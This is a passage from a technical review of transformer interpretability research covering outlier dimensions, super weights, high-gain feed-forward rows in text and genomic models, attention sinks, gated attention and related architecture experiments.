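$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but it drops to zero without the first coordinate.

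Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same effect in four language models and called the coordinates responsible "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of GPT-2, three of 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99%. Zeroing these coordinates in the last layer barely changed either model's predictions.

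They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing vectors, so that a few coordinates no longer dominate the similarity measure. In almost every layer, this brought the models' similarity scores closer to human judgments of which words are related. It also showed that the last layers keep much of the information about word meaning that earlier researchers had concluded was lost.

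Researchers still have to correct for this. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before calculating any of their measures in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that measures based on the rank order of coordinates work better than cosine similarity when a few coordinates dominate.

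Extreme values can also distort estimates of how many dimensions a model uses. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many directions they needed to explain most of the variation in a layer's vectors. A handful was enough in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but not in those of Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The largest values in those layers reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani attribute these values to outlier dimensions, but the maximum alone doesn't show whether a coordinate is large for most tokens or has a massive activation on one. In either case, a few very large values can produce a low count on their own, just as they can produce low entropy.

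## High-gain feed-forward rows in text and genomic models

Massive activations come from a few unusual feed-forward weights, and some researchers have removed those weights instead of the activations. Zeroing a single weight can ruin some language models. But when Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed a high-gain row in each of 22 models, the loss barely changed in most of them, and nothing they measured in the row's weights reliably predicted the damage.

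### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, use the term "super weight" for a single parameter whose removal ruins a model. Llama-7B has one among its 7 billion parameters, at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of the feed-forward output matrix in layer 2 (layer, row and column numbers here start from zero). The researchers compared zeroing this weight with zeroing 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than the super weight.

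| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

A short text is enough to find a super weight. The number that a feed-forward layer adds to coordinate $j$ for token $i$ is a sum over the layer's hidden units:

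$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk},$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the value of hidden unit $k$ and $W_{jk}$ is an output weight. If one hidden value and its weight are both far larger than the others, their product accounts for nearly the whole sum. A spike in the layer's output then gives the row $j$, and a spike among the hidden values gives the column $k$. Yu and colleagues zero the weight they find and repeat the search until the large spikes are gone. Most models they examined have no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has six. They describe super weights as always being in early layers, but their own list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers.

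Super weights help create massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight is in row 2,533, and 2,533 is also one of the two coordinates where the model's massive activations occur. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B reduced that model's massive activation by 75%.

The last row of the table shows that restoring the activation recovers about 43% of the lost accuracy. This figure may be too high because the repaired model's scores on two of the seven tests match the unaltered model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. Without those two tests, recovery is 31%. In either case, the super weight must do something besides producing the massive activation, perhaps through its effect on the same coordinate in other tokens.

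Removing Llama-7B's super weight roughly doubles the probability it gives "the" and raises the probability of commas about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress common words. But as with BERT's outlier dimensions, the shift could instead result from general damage to the model.

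### Results that vary with the model and the test

Removing similar weights harms some models much more than others. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the input weights of five hidden units in the feed-forward layer where massive activations begin, choosing the units with the largest values on the BOS token. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 73.0% to 39.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 81.3% to 38.1% in Llama-3.1-405B. In the Phi-3 models, the effect depended on size. The Gemma-2 models lost almost no accuracy, even when Oh and colleagues zeroed all the input weights in that layer.

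Gemma-2-2B still relies on massive activations, since zeroing them directly multiplied its perplexity by more than 12. Their values keep rising with depth, so other layers may still produce them when the weights in one layer are removed.

Mixture-of-experts models have a counterpart to super weights. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of experts create the massive activations. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its average accuracy from 70.2% to 55.0%. Removing 10 of the 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1 cut its average on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing the same number of random experts had almost no effect.

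DeepSeek-R1 lost nearly all its ability to solve problems, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so it could still predict ordinary text fairly well. By contrast, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing two of OLMo-7B's super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024 but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A small change in one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model does not need the component.

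Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest feed-forward output weights in each of five newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and they concluded that super weights are not universal. This does not follow, because the weights they zeroed may not have been the models' super weights. In Llama-7B, for example, the super weight is not the largest weight. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

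### Finding a high-gain row and describing its weights

Tzanakakis and colleagues remove whole rows of the output matrix instead of single weights. A row contains all the weights that write to one coordinate, including any super weight. Their detector accepts a row if its activation ratio, the ratio of the row's largest output to the layer's median, is at least 5.

In Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, the row with the highest ratio contains the published super weight. In OLMo-7B, the detector selects row 269 of layer 2, but the published super weight is in row 269 of layer 1. Zeroing the detector's row raised the loss by 2.4%, compared with 111.8% for the published row. The detector supplied the rows for 16 of the 22 models in the main experiment. For the other six, including these three, the researchers kept rows from earlier searches.

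In all 20 models where the researchers could check, the chosen row had the largest output in its layer on each of 24 new inputs. But input format can matter. The chosen row in DNABERT-2, a DNA model, has a ratio of 153 when the input includes the model's special tokens and about 1 without them.

To describe a row by its weights alone, Tzanakakis and colleagues use the matrix $U_k$ from the quadratic formula for massive activations. Its singular values $\sigma_j$ give two measures, the overall size of the matrix and its spectral concentration:

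$$\|U_k\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the size is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, and the concentration is 9/11, or about 0.82. A concentration of 1 means the row responds to only one pair of directions in its input. Among the chosen rows, the concentration ranges from 0.389 in NTv3, another DNA model, to 0.9996 in EuroBERT-610M, a text model.

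The experiment compares each chosen row, called the candidate, with two sets of controls from the same layer. The first set is five random rows, whose matrices are 3% to 8% as large as the candidate's. The second is the five largest rows other than the candidate, included because a candidate could do more damage than the random rows just by being larger. These large controls are typically about a fifth of the candidate's size, though in one model two are larger than the candidate. Every candidate is more concentrated than all its random controls, but in 7 of the 22 models at least one large control is more concentrated than the candidate.

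### The 22-model census

The census covers ten language models that generate text, six that fill in hidden words, four genomic models that generate DNA sequences and two that fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had already reported, in *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, that outliers make genomic models such as DNABERT-2 harder to compress and fine-tune.

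Tzanakakis and colleagues chose all the rows before measuring any damage. Then, in separate tests, they halved each row's weights and set them to zero, recording the percentage change in the model's loss each time.

| Measurement | Weights halved | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Models where the candidate did more harm than the median random control | 18 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Models where it did more harm than the median large control | 20 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
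| Median gap between the candidate and the random controls | 0.60 points | 0.88 points |
| Median rise in loss for the large controls | 0.035% | 0.110% |

Extreme activations, but not large weights, therefore help identify a row that matters more than its neighbours. Zeroing the control rows with large weights had almost no effect.

Zeroing the candidate had effects ranging from a 0.79% fall in loss to a 698.87% rise. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so for a model with a perplexity of 10, a 0.88% rise in loss would increase perplexity to 10.2, and a 698.87% rise would increase it to about 97 million. The lower end of the range is uncertain because, elsewhere in the paper, Tzanakakis and colleagues report that zeroing DNABERT-2's candidate lowered its loss by 13.2%. They do not explain the conflict.

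Spectral concentration did not predict the effect. Its rank correlation with the change in loss was 0.074, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order. With only 22 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The candidate's size relative to its layer had a correlation of 0.441 across all the models, but −0.042 among the ten that generate text. Those ten are easier to compare because they were tested with the same kind of loss on the same text.

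The same mismatch occurs within single models. In GENERator-EUK-3B, which generates DNA sequences for organisms such as animals and plants, at least one large control is more concentrated than the candidate, but zeroing the candidate did at least ten times as much damage.

Tzanakakis and colleagues caution that their models are not a random sample and differ in architecture, training data, tokenizer and loss type. They also tested only one candidate row per model, so a small effect does not show that the model has no critical row. For example, OLMo-7B would have looked far less dependent on a single row if they had tested the row the detector chose.

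The census also did not use mean ablation, so a row that only supplies a constant could look as important as one that carries information about the input.

### Thirty-six rows in one layer

Comparing different models cannot show whether damage increases with the activation ratio, because the models differ in many other ways. Tzanakakis and colleagues therefore chose 36 rows from across the whole range of activation ratios in a single layer of GENERator-EUK-3B and zeroed them one at a time. They did the same in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model.

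Among the 21 rows in each model with ratios below 5, the ratio did not usefully predict damage. Among the 15 rows at or above 5, those with higher ratios tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.639 in GENERator and 0.975 in SmolLM2. The researchers set the threshold in advance but decided to analyse the two groups separately only after seeing the data, so they call this result exploratory.

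A correlation of 0.975 still allows large exceptions. In layer 7 of SmolLM2, zeroing row 749, which has the second-highest ratio of the 2,048 rows (358.6), raised the loss by only 2.2%, while zeroing row 161, which has the fourth-highest (63.5), raised it by 287.2%. The census candidate, row 227, has a ratio of 3,181.7 and the largest effect in the census.

### Rows 227, 161 and 749 in SmolLM2

The researchers then zeroed these three rows in pairs. If the rows acted independently, the damage from zeroing two of them would equal the sum of their separate effects.

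| Rows set to zero | Rise in loss | Sum of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% | – |
| 161 | 287.2% | – |
| 749 | 2.2% | – |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% |

Zeroing rows 227 and 161 together did slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects, and zeroing 227 and 749 together did slightly more. Surprisingly, zeroing row 161 was disastrous when row 749 was intact but made no difference when row 749 had already been zeroed.

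A bug in the code that removes and restores rows could produce the same pattern. Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same values. The order in which they removed the rows did not affect the results either.

They do not propose a mechanism, but a simple calculation shows how such a result could arise. Suppose that row 161 writes the number $a = 1$ and row 749 writes $b = 6$. A unit in a later layer computes

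$$\max(0,\; b - 6a),$$

and any output above zero disrupts the model's predictions. The intact model gives 0. Zeroing row 749 also gives 0, because $b - 6a$ is then negative. Zeroing row 161 gives 6, which causes damage, and zeroing both rows gives 0 again. In this example, row 161 is needed only to offset row 749. No one has tested whether SmolLM2 contains anything like it.

Tzanakakis and colleagues argue that the weights are evidence against the simplest explanation of this kind. Rows 161 and 749 point in more similar directions than any other pair among the 200 largest rows in the layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.395. They reason that two rows that cancel each other should point in opposite directions. This argument is not conclusive, because the rows write to different coordinates. Similar weights mean only that the two outputs tend to rise and fall together, and a later layer could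 still subtract one from the other.

The census recorded only row 227 for this model and missed row 161. It could also have missed critical rows in the other models it covered.

### Two weak rows in DNABERT-2

In DNABERT-2, by contrast, two feed-forward rows have a large effect only when both are zeroed. The model learns by predicting hidden parts of DNA sequences, and Tzanakakis and colleagues tested it on 256 stretches of the human genome. Zeroing row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and zeroing row 294 of the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate effects.

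The rows may be backups for each other, so the model works as long as it has one of them. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment does not test it. When the researchers halved the rows' weights instead of zeroing them, the interaction was much weaker, with a joint effect only 0.0528 above the sum of the separate effects. This also fits, because two half-strength rows could still provide most of what the model needs from them.

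To test whether interactions matter beyond this pair, the researchers removed many different combinations of ten high-gain rows. They fitted one formula that gave each row its own fixed effect and another that added a term for each of the 45 possible pairs, then used both to predict the damage from 20 combinations not used for fitting. The formula without pair terms explained 58% of the variation in damage, and the one with them explained 79%. Rows 264 and 294 had the largest pair term, although the fitting data did not include the test that removed only those two.

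### A GENERator row that acts at the first position

In GENERator-EUK-3B, the candidate is row 2,371 of layer 4. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed its output at some positions in the sequence and kept it at others, without changing the model's weights.

| Where the row's output was missing | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.385 |
| Every position | 8.754 |
| Only the BOS token | 8.722 |
| Every position except the BOS token | 6.386 |
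| Every position, then restored at the BOS token | 6.386 |
| Every position, then restored at one other position | 8.754 |

Nearly all the damage comes from losing the row's output at the BOS token. The researchers express this as a rescue fraction, the share of the damage that an intervention prevents. Keeping only the output at the BOS token gives

$$\frac{8.754 - 6.386}{8.754 - 6.385} \approx 0.9996.$$

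Without this row, GENERator's loss rises by 37%, and the model predicts worse than random guessing. GENERator reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 possible blocks would give a loss of 8.32. The same percentage rise could mean much less in a model with a lower starting loss, which is another reason to be careful when comparing effects across the census.

The position also suggests what the row does. Because of the causal mask, its output at the BOS token is the same for every sequence. The model therefore depends on a constant, as the bias account of massive activations predicts, so mean ablation at that token would do no harm.

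This constant may help create an attention sink. In GENERator, the first position receives 37.9% of the attention, about 33 times an even share, and the row's output is also largest there. Tzanakakis and colleagues did not intervene on attention and do not claim that the row causes the sink. The evidence for a causal link is stronger in mixture-of-experts models, where Su and colleagues found that attention sinks collapsed when they removed the experts that produce massive activations.

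Zeroing row 2,371 also lowered the share of the letters G and C in the DNA that GENERator produced from 42% to 31%, and restoring the row's output at the BOS token brought it back to 41%. The drop is probably a side effect of damaging the model rather than a sign that the row controls the composition of the sequence. The share fell in the same way when the researchers replaced the row's weights with a random vector, scaled so that the loss was about as high as with the row removed. They tried only one random vector, and they caution that the results for this row may not apply to other rows or other genomic models.

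## Models trained without the structure

Ablation removes a structure from a trained model, whose other parts may have come to depend on it during training. To learn whether a model needs the structure at all, researchers can change the design, train a new model from scratch and compare it with an ordinary one. If the new model lacks the structure and predicts text just as well, the structure's form is dispensable. Its function may be dispensable too, in which case nothing in the new model performs it. Otherwise, another component performs the function, and researchers should be able to find and test that component.

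### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models in the style of LLaMA on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Some of the changes concerned normalisation. The standard design, which normalises only the input to each step, is called pre-norm. Sandwich normalisation also normalises each step's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how large a value any single step can write. In a variant of this design, the input normalisation applies only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate,

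$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. Because the function treats every coordinate separately, one huge value cannot shrink the others as it does in RMSNorm.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
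| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation falls by a factor of 7 to 41, but the sinks remain and the models predict text about equally well, so massive activations are not necessary for sinks or for good text prediction. This is compatible with the earlier finding that removing massive activations from LLaMA3 8B abolishes its sinks, because a model trained with massive activations can learn to build its sinks from them. The DynamicTanh model, which has to learn another way, still uses its first token as a sink through what Sun, Canziani and colleagues call "alternative strategies".

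The exact sink rates are weaker evidence than the overall pattern, because they also depend on how long a model trains. Doubling the training data for the standard design raised its sink rate to 63.3% and roughly halved its largest activation, to 1,848.

### Feed-forward design and head size

Massive activations also form without the gated feed-forward step that amplifies them in LLaMA. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced that step with an older two-layer design, the largest activation was 3,369. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward steps. In the last two models, the values built up gradually over many layers. All three models had sink rates between 58.9% and 73.9%, higher than the standard model's.

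The size of the attention heads, meaning the length of their query and key vectors, matters much more for sinks.

| Number of heads | Head size | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

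In the first three rows, the total capacity of attention changes along with the head size. In the last three, the product of the two numbers stays at the standard model's 4,096, and larger heads still produce more sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that longer vectors leave more room to separate the first token's key from the others.

The models with the fewest sinks here also predict text worst. Sinks may help, or very small heads may simply be bad at matching queries with keys, so these results cannot show whether a model needs sinks.

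### Gated attention

A more direct experiment gives each head another way to output nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output of each head by numbers between zero and one:

$$o'_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $x_i$ is the normalised input for that token and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix.

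Suppose a head should output only 2% of what it would normally add. A gate can take the value 0.02. A sink with a value vector of zero would have to receive 98% of the attention, which requires a score of about 6.2 if ten other tokens each have a score of 0, or about 10.8 if there are 1,000 such tokens.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and several kinds of gates. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

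| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate number for each coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that does not depend on the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
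| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gates that nearly eliminate the sink can turn off one head for one token. A gate on the value vectors cannot do this, because it depends on the token that receives attention and so affects every later token that attends to that token. A gate with a minimum of 0.5 cannot turn a head off, and it leaves the sink almost intact.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models. A separate gate for each head reduced the sink rate to 6.4% when the model computed the gate from the token's current vector, but only to 41.1% when the model computed it from the token's position and 41.3% when the gate was fixed. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three models.

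This is good evidence that the sink's function of switching heads off has moved to the gate. A further test would be to hold a trained model's gates at their average values. If the gates have taken over this function, the heads should then add unwanted output and the predictions should get worse. The gate may not replace everything a sink does, since gated vision transformers still formed broadcast sinks.

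The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence that sinks are harmful. The model with the gate that cannot go below 0.5 still has its sink, yet it shows almost half of the improvement. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map of limited rank, and any nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. Normalising each head's output, which is also nonlinear, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate.

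Gating also allowed a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters to train normally at a high learning rate, where the same model without a gate failed to train. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, a gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and an ordinary one scored 79.5. When both were extended to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their rotary position encoding, without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a sink's attention scores are tuned to the original encoding, while the gate does not depend on it. If so, the gate performs the function more robustly than the sink.

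The effect of gating may depend on scale. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin could not reproduce it in models with about one million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). These models are thousands of times smaller than the others, so the result is only a minor objection.

### Outliers that rescale the other coordinates

Normalisation gives outlier dimensions a possible function too. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model uses these dimensions, which they call "residual sinks", to control the size of everything else in the residual stream. They call this process "outlier-driven rescaling".

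The outlier does this through RMSNorm, just as a massive activation shrinks the rest of its vector. In a vector of 2,048 coordinates, all of size 1, raising one to 100 shrinks the others to 0.41. The outlier itself becomes about 41, but a gain of 0.006, typical of these dimensions, reduces it to 0.25, so it contributes little of its own to the next step.

Outlier dimensions play a different role in the last layer of pythia-12b, where unusual gains help produce large values that favor common words. An outlier dimension could therefore rescale a vector in one place and favor certain words in another.

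To test their account, Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. They capped every value in the residual stream of some of these models.

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, values capped at 100 | – | Training failed |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
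| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, learned scaling before normalisation | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping values at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but a cap of 10 did little harm in a model with gated attention. Most of the need for huge values seems to come from attention. The small remaining loss of 0.003 suggests that the outlier dimensions also contribute to it.

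The last two rows show two ways to preserve the rescaling. Learned scaling multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number before normalisation, so a coordinate of ordinary size can become an outlier just for that calculation. In one coordinate this number reached 7.19, and the gain after normalisation was only 0.06. The outlier has moved from the residual stream into the weights, but the computation is essentially the same. In the other design, a small gate rescales the normalised vector $y$ directly:

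$$y' = y \odot \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big).$$

This gate does the rescaling that previously required an outlier. In a larger model of 24.6 billion parameters, the gate raised the average score on eleven tests from 52.7 to 54.8, while learned scaling raised it to 53.0. As with gated attention, the extra nonlinearity may account for some of this gain.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that DynamicTanh increased loss, equivalent to about 29% higher perplexity, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no drop in performance. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh worked only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for both designs. Normalisation, and the outliers that act through it, might matter mainly because they let a model train stably at a high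 learning rate. Training both designs at several rates in the same setting would test this.

Released models also suggest that outlier dimensions and attention sinks have separate functions. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, weak sinks and no prominent massive activations, but its coordinate 1,572 is still unusually large on all tokens. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, has outlier dimensions even though a learned parameter replaces its attention sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues leave open why a model benefits from rescaling its vectors at all.

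### A protected output channel

If massive activations are a side effect of using one residual stream for everything, dividing the stream might prevent them. Vemula (2026) tested this idea in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The modified model has a scratch stream $D$, which layers can write to and erase from, and a protected stream $C$, which layers can only add to:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell).$$

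Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between zero and one, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions from $C$ alone.

Vemula measured two properties of the outliers. The outlier ratio compares the coordinate with the largest average size to the median coordinate. The start-token concentration is the largest coordinate's size on the first token divided by its average size on all tokens. The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters, which all had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7.

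| Stream | Outlier ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Divided model, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Divided model, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Divided model, protected stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier reappeared in the protected stream, smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. Models with 160 million parameters gave a similar result, with a concentration of 3.04. A penalty six times as strong, meant to make the model add to the protected stream less often, increased the concentration further. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever they compute their predictions from, which suggests it has a function.

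A simpler explanation for the table is that the model may just be copying the outlier from the scratch stream to the protected stream. The outlier is in coordinate 22 of both streams, and the protected stream consists of copies of the scratch stream that have passed through $P$, which starts training as the identity map. Even with the stream divided, attention still takes its input from the scratch stream, where a first-token outlier could help create a sink.

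The model with normalised queries and keys has almost no outlier on the first token and predicts text about as well as the others, which is also evidence that the outlier serves no necessary function. Zeroing coordinate 22 only in the protected stream would show whether the model uses the copy there.

### Learnable sinks

GPT-OSS gives each attention head an artificial sink. A learned number $b$ joins the softmax denominator, but no token or value vector goes with it:

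$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The weights on the real tokens can now sum to less than one. If $b$ is 3 and ten tokens all have a score of 0, they receive 33% of the attention between them. If one of them has a score of 6 instead, the total rises to 95%.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that a learnable sink removes attention sinks from the real tokens in GPT-OSS. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company MiniMax had less success with the same idea in a 10-billion-parameter test model. The learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the learnable sink out of its final design.

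Some heads may have kept their first-token sinks because $b$ is the same for every token. A head cannot raise $b$ for a particular query, but a query can align more closely with the first token's key. Or the first token in those heads may have a substantial value vector, which an artificial sink without a value cannot replace. Measuring these value vectors would help to decide between the two explanations. If they are long, the learnable sink has taken over only the no-op function.

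In MiniMax's sparse attention, each token also attends to only a few blocks of text. Early versions always included the first block, to preserve the sink. When Lai and colleagues removed this rule, the model learned to select the first block anyway. Most test scores barely changed, although the two versions differed by about four points on a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens.

### Encouraging sinks instead

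If gates and sinks perform the same function, helping a model form sinks should work about as well as adding gates. Peng and colleagues tried two ways to do this without adding parameters. One reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token. With a vector $m$ that is 1 in those coordinates and 0 elsewhere, every layer first applies

$$h_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} m \odot h_t & \text{if } t = 1, \\ (1-m) \odot h_t & \text{if } t > 1. \end{cases}$$

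The first token is then easy to recognise, and its vector needs no massive activations to suppress the other coordinates. The other method excludes the prediction at the BOS token from the training loss. The model always makes the same prediction there about how texts begin, and Peng and colleagues argue that learning it interferes with forming the sink.

The table shows average scores over five tests for models with about 1.4 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues enlarged the feed-forward layers of the models without gates to keep the comparison fair.

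| Model | Sink rate, 20 billion tokens | Score, 20 billion tokens | Sink rate, 100 billion tokens | Score, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 52.3 | 86% | 61.6 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6 | 2% | 61.6 |
| 16 reserved coordinates | 71% | 54.6 | 93% | 61.1 |
| No BOS prediction | 51% | 53.9 | 72% | 61.2 |

After 20 billion tokens, the model with reserved coordinates and the gated model had equal scores, though the model with reserved coordinates had strong sinks and the gated model had almost none. The same was true at two higher learning rates. The model with reserved coordinates also had much shorter vectors at the first position, so it is another case of sinks without massive activations.

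Peng and colleagues conclude that forming sinks early improves training. Their claim that higher sink rates go with better scores does not hold for the gated model, or for the model without BOS prediction, which beats the standard model despite a slightly lower sink rate. The results fit better with the idea that models benefit from having an early way to switch heads off, whether through a sink or a gate. The standard model has not finished forming its sinks after 20 billion tokens, but it has by 100 billion, when the other designs no longer have an advantage.

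The table does not support Peng and colleagues' further claim that their methods consistently outperform the standard model in the longer runs. The best result, 61.9, came from a version with 32 reserved coordinates and was only 0.3 points above the standard model.

### Training without short contexts

Every model without sinks in these experiments had a gate or another substitute. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also reduced sinks by changing which predictions counted towards the training loss, without adding any component.

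| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the model was trained only on predictions with at least 1,000 tokens of context, most of its sinks disappeared, usually without raising perplexity. Its massive activations became up to eleven times larger. Sinks can exist without massive activations, and this result shows that massive activations can also exist without widespread sinks.

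Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly support short-range prediction by letting some heads ignore distant text. Rizwan and colleagues found that changing only the training objective almost eliminated the sink in very small models. These results are the best evidence so far that the sink's function itself is dispensable under some training conditions. They also challenge the theory that sinks limit mixing, because that theory predicts that models need more sinks for longer texts.

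The function could still have moved to a later token. The heads may attend to a full stop or a line break, as they do in Mistral-7B without its BOS token, and the sink rate does not include this attention. The enormous activations make this plausible, and measuring attention to every position would test it.

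## Networks that differ only in their random seed

Removing massive activations ruins some model families and barely affects others, but the families differ in architecture and training data as well as by chance. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers train the same architecture on the same data several times and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the data. Models that also differ in design will probably vary at least as much as models that differ only in seed.

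### One algorithm built from different parts

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in sequence is equivalent to doing a single operation from the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, for example. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and must output their combination $ab$.

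All the networks learned versions of one algorithm. It uses a representation, which in this context assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network converts $a$ and $b$ to matrices, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

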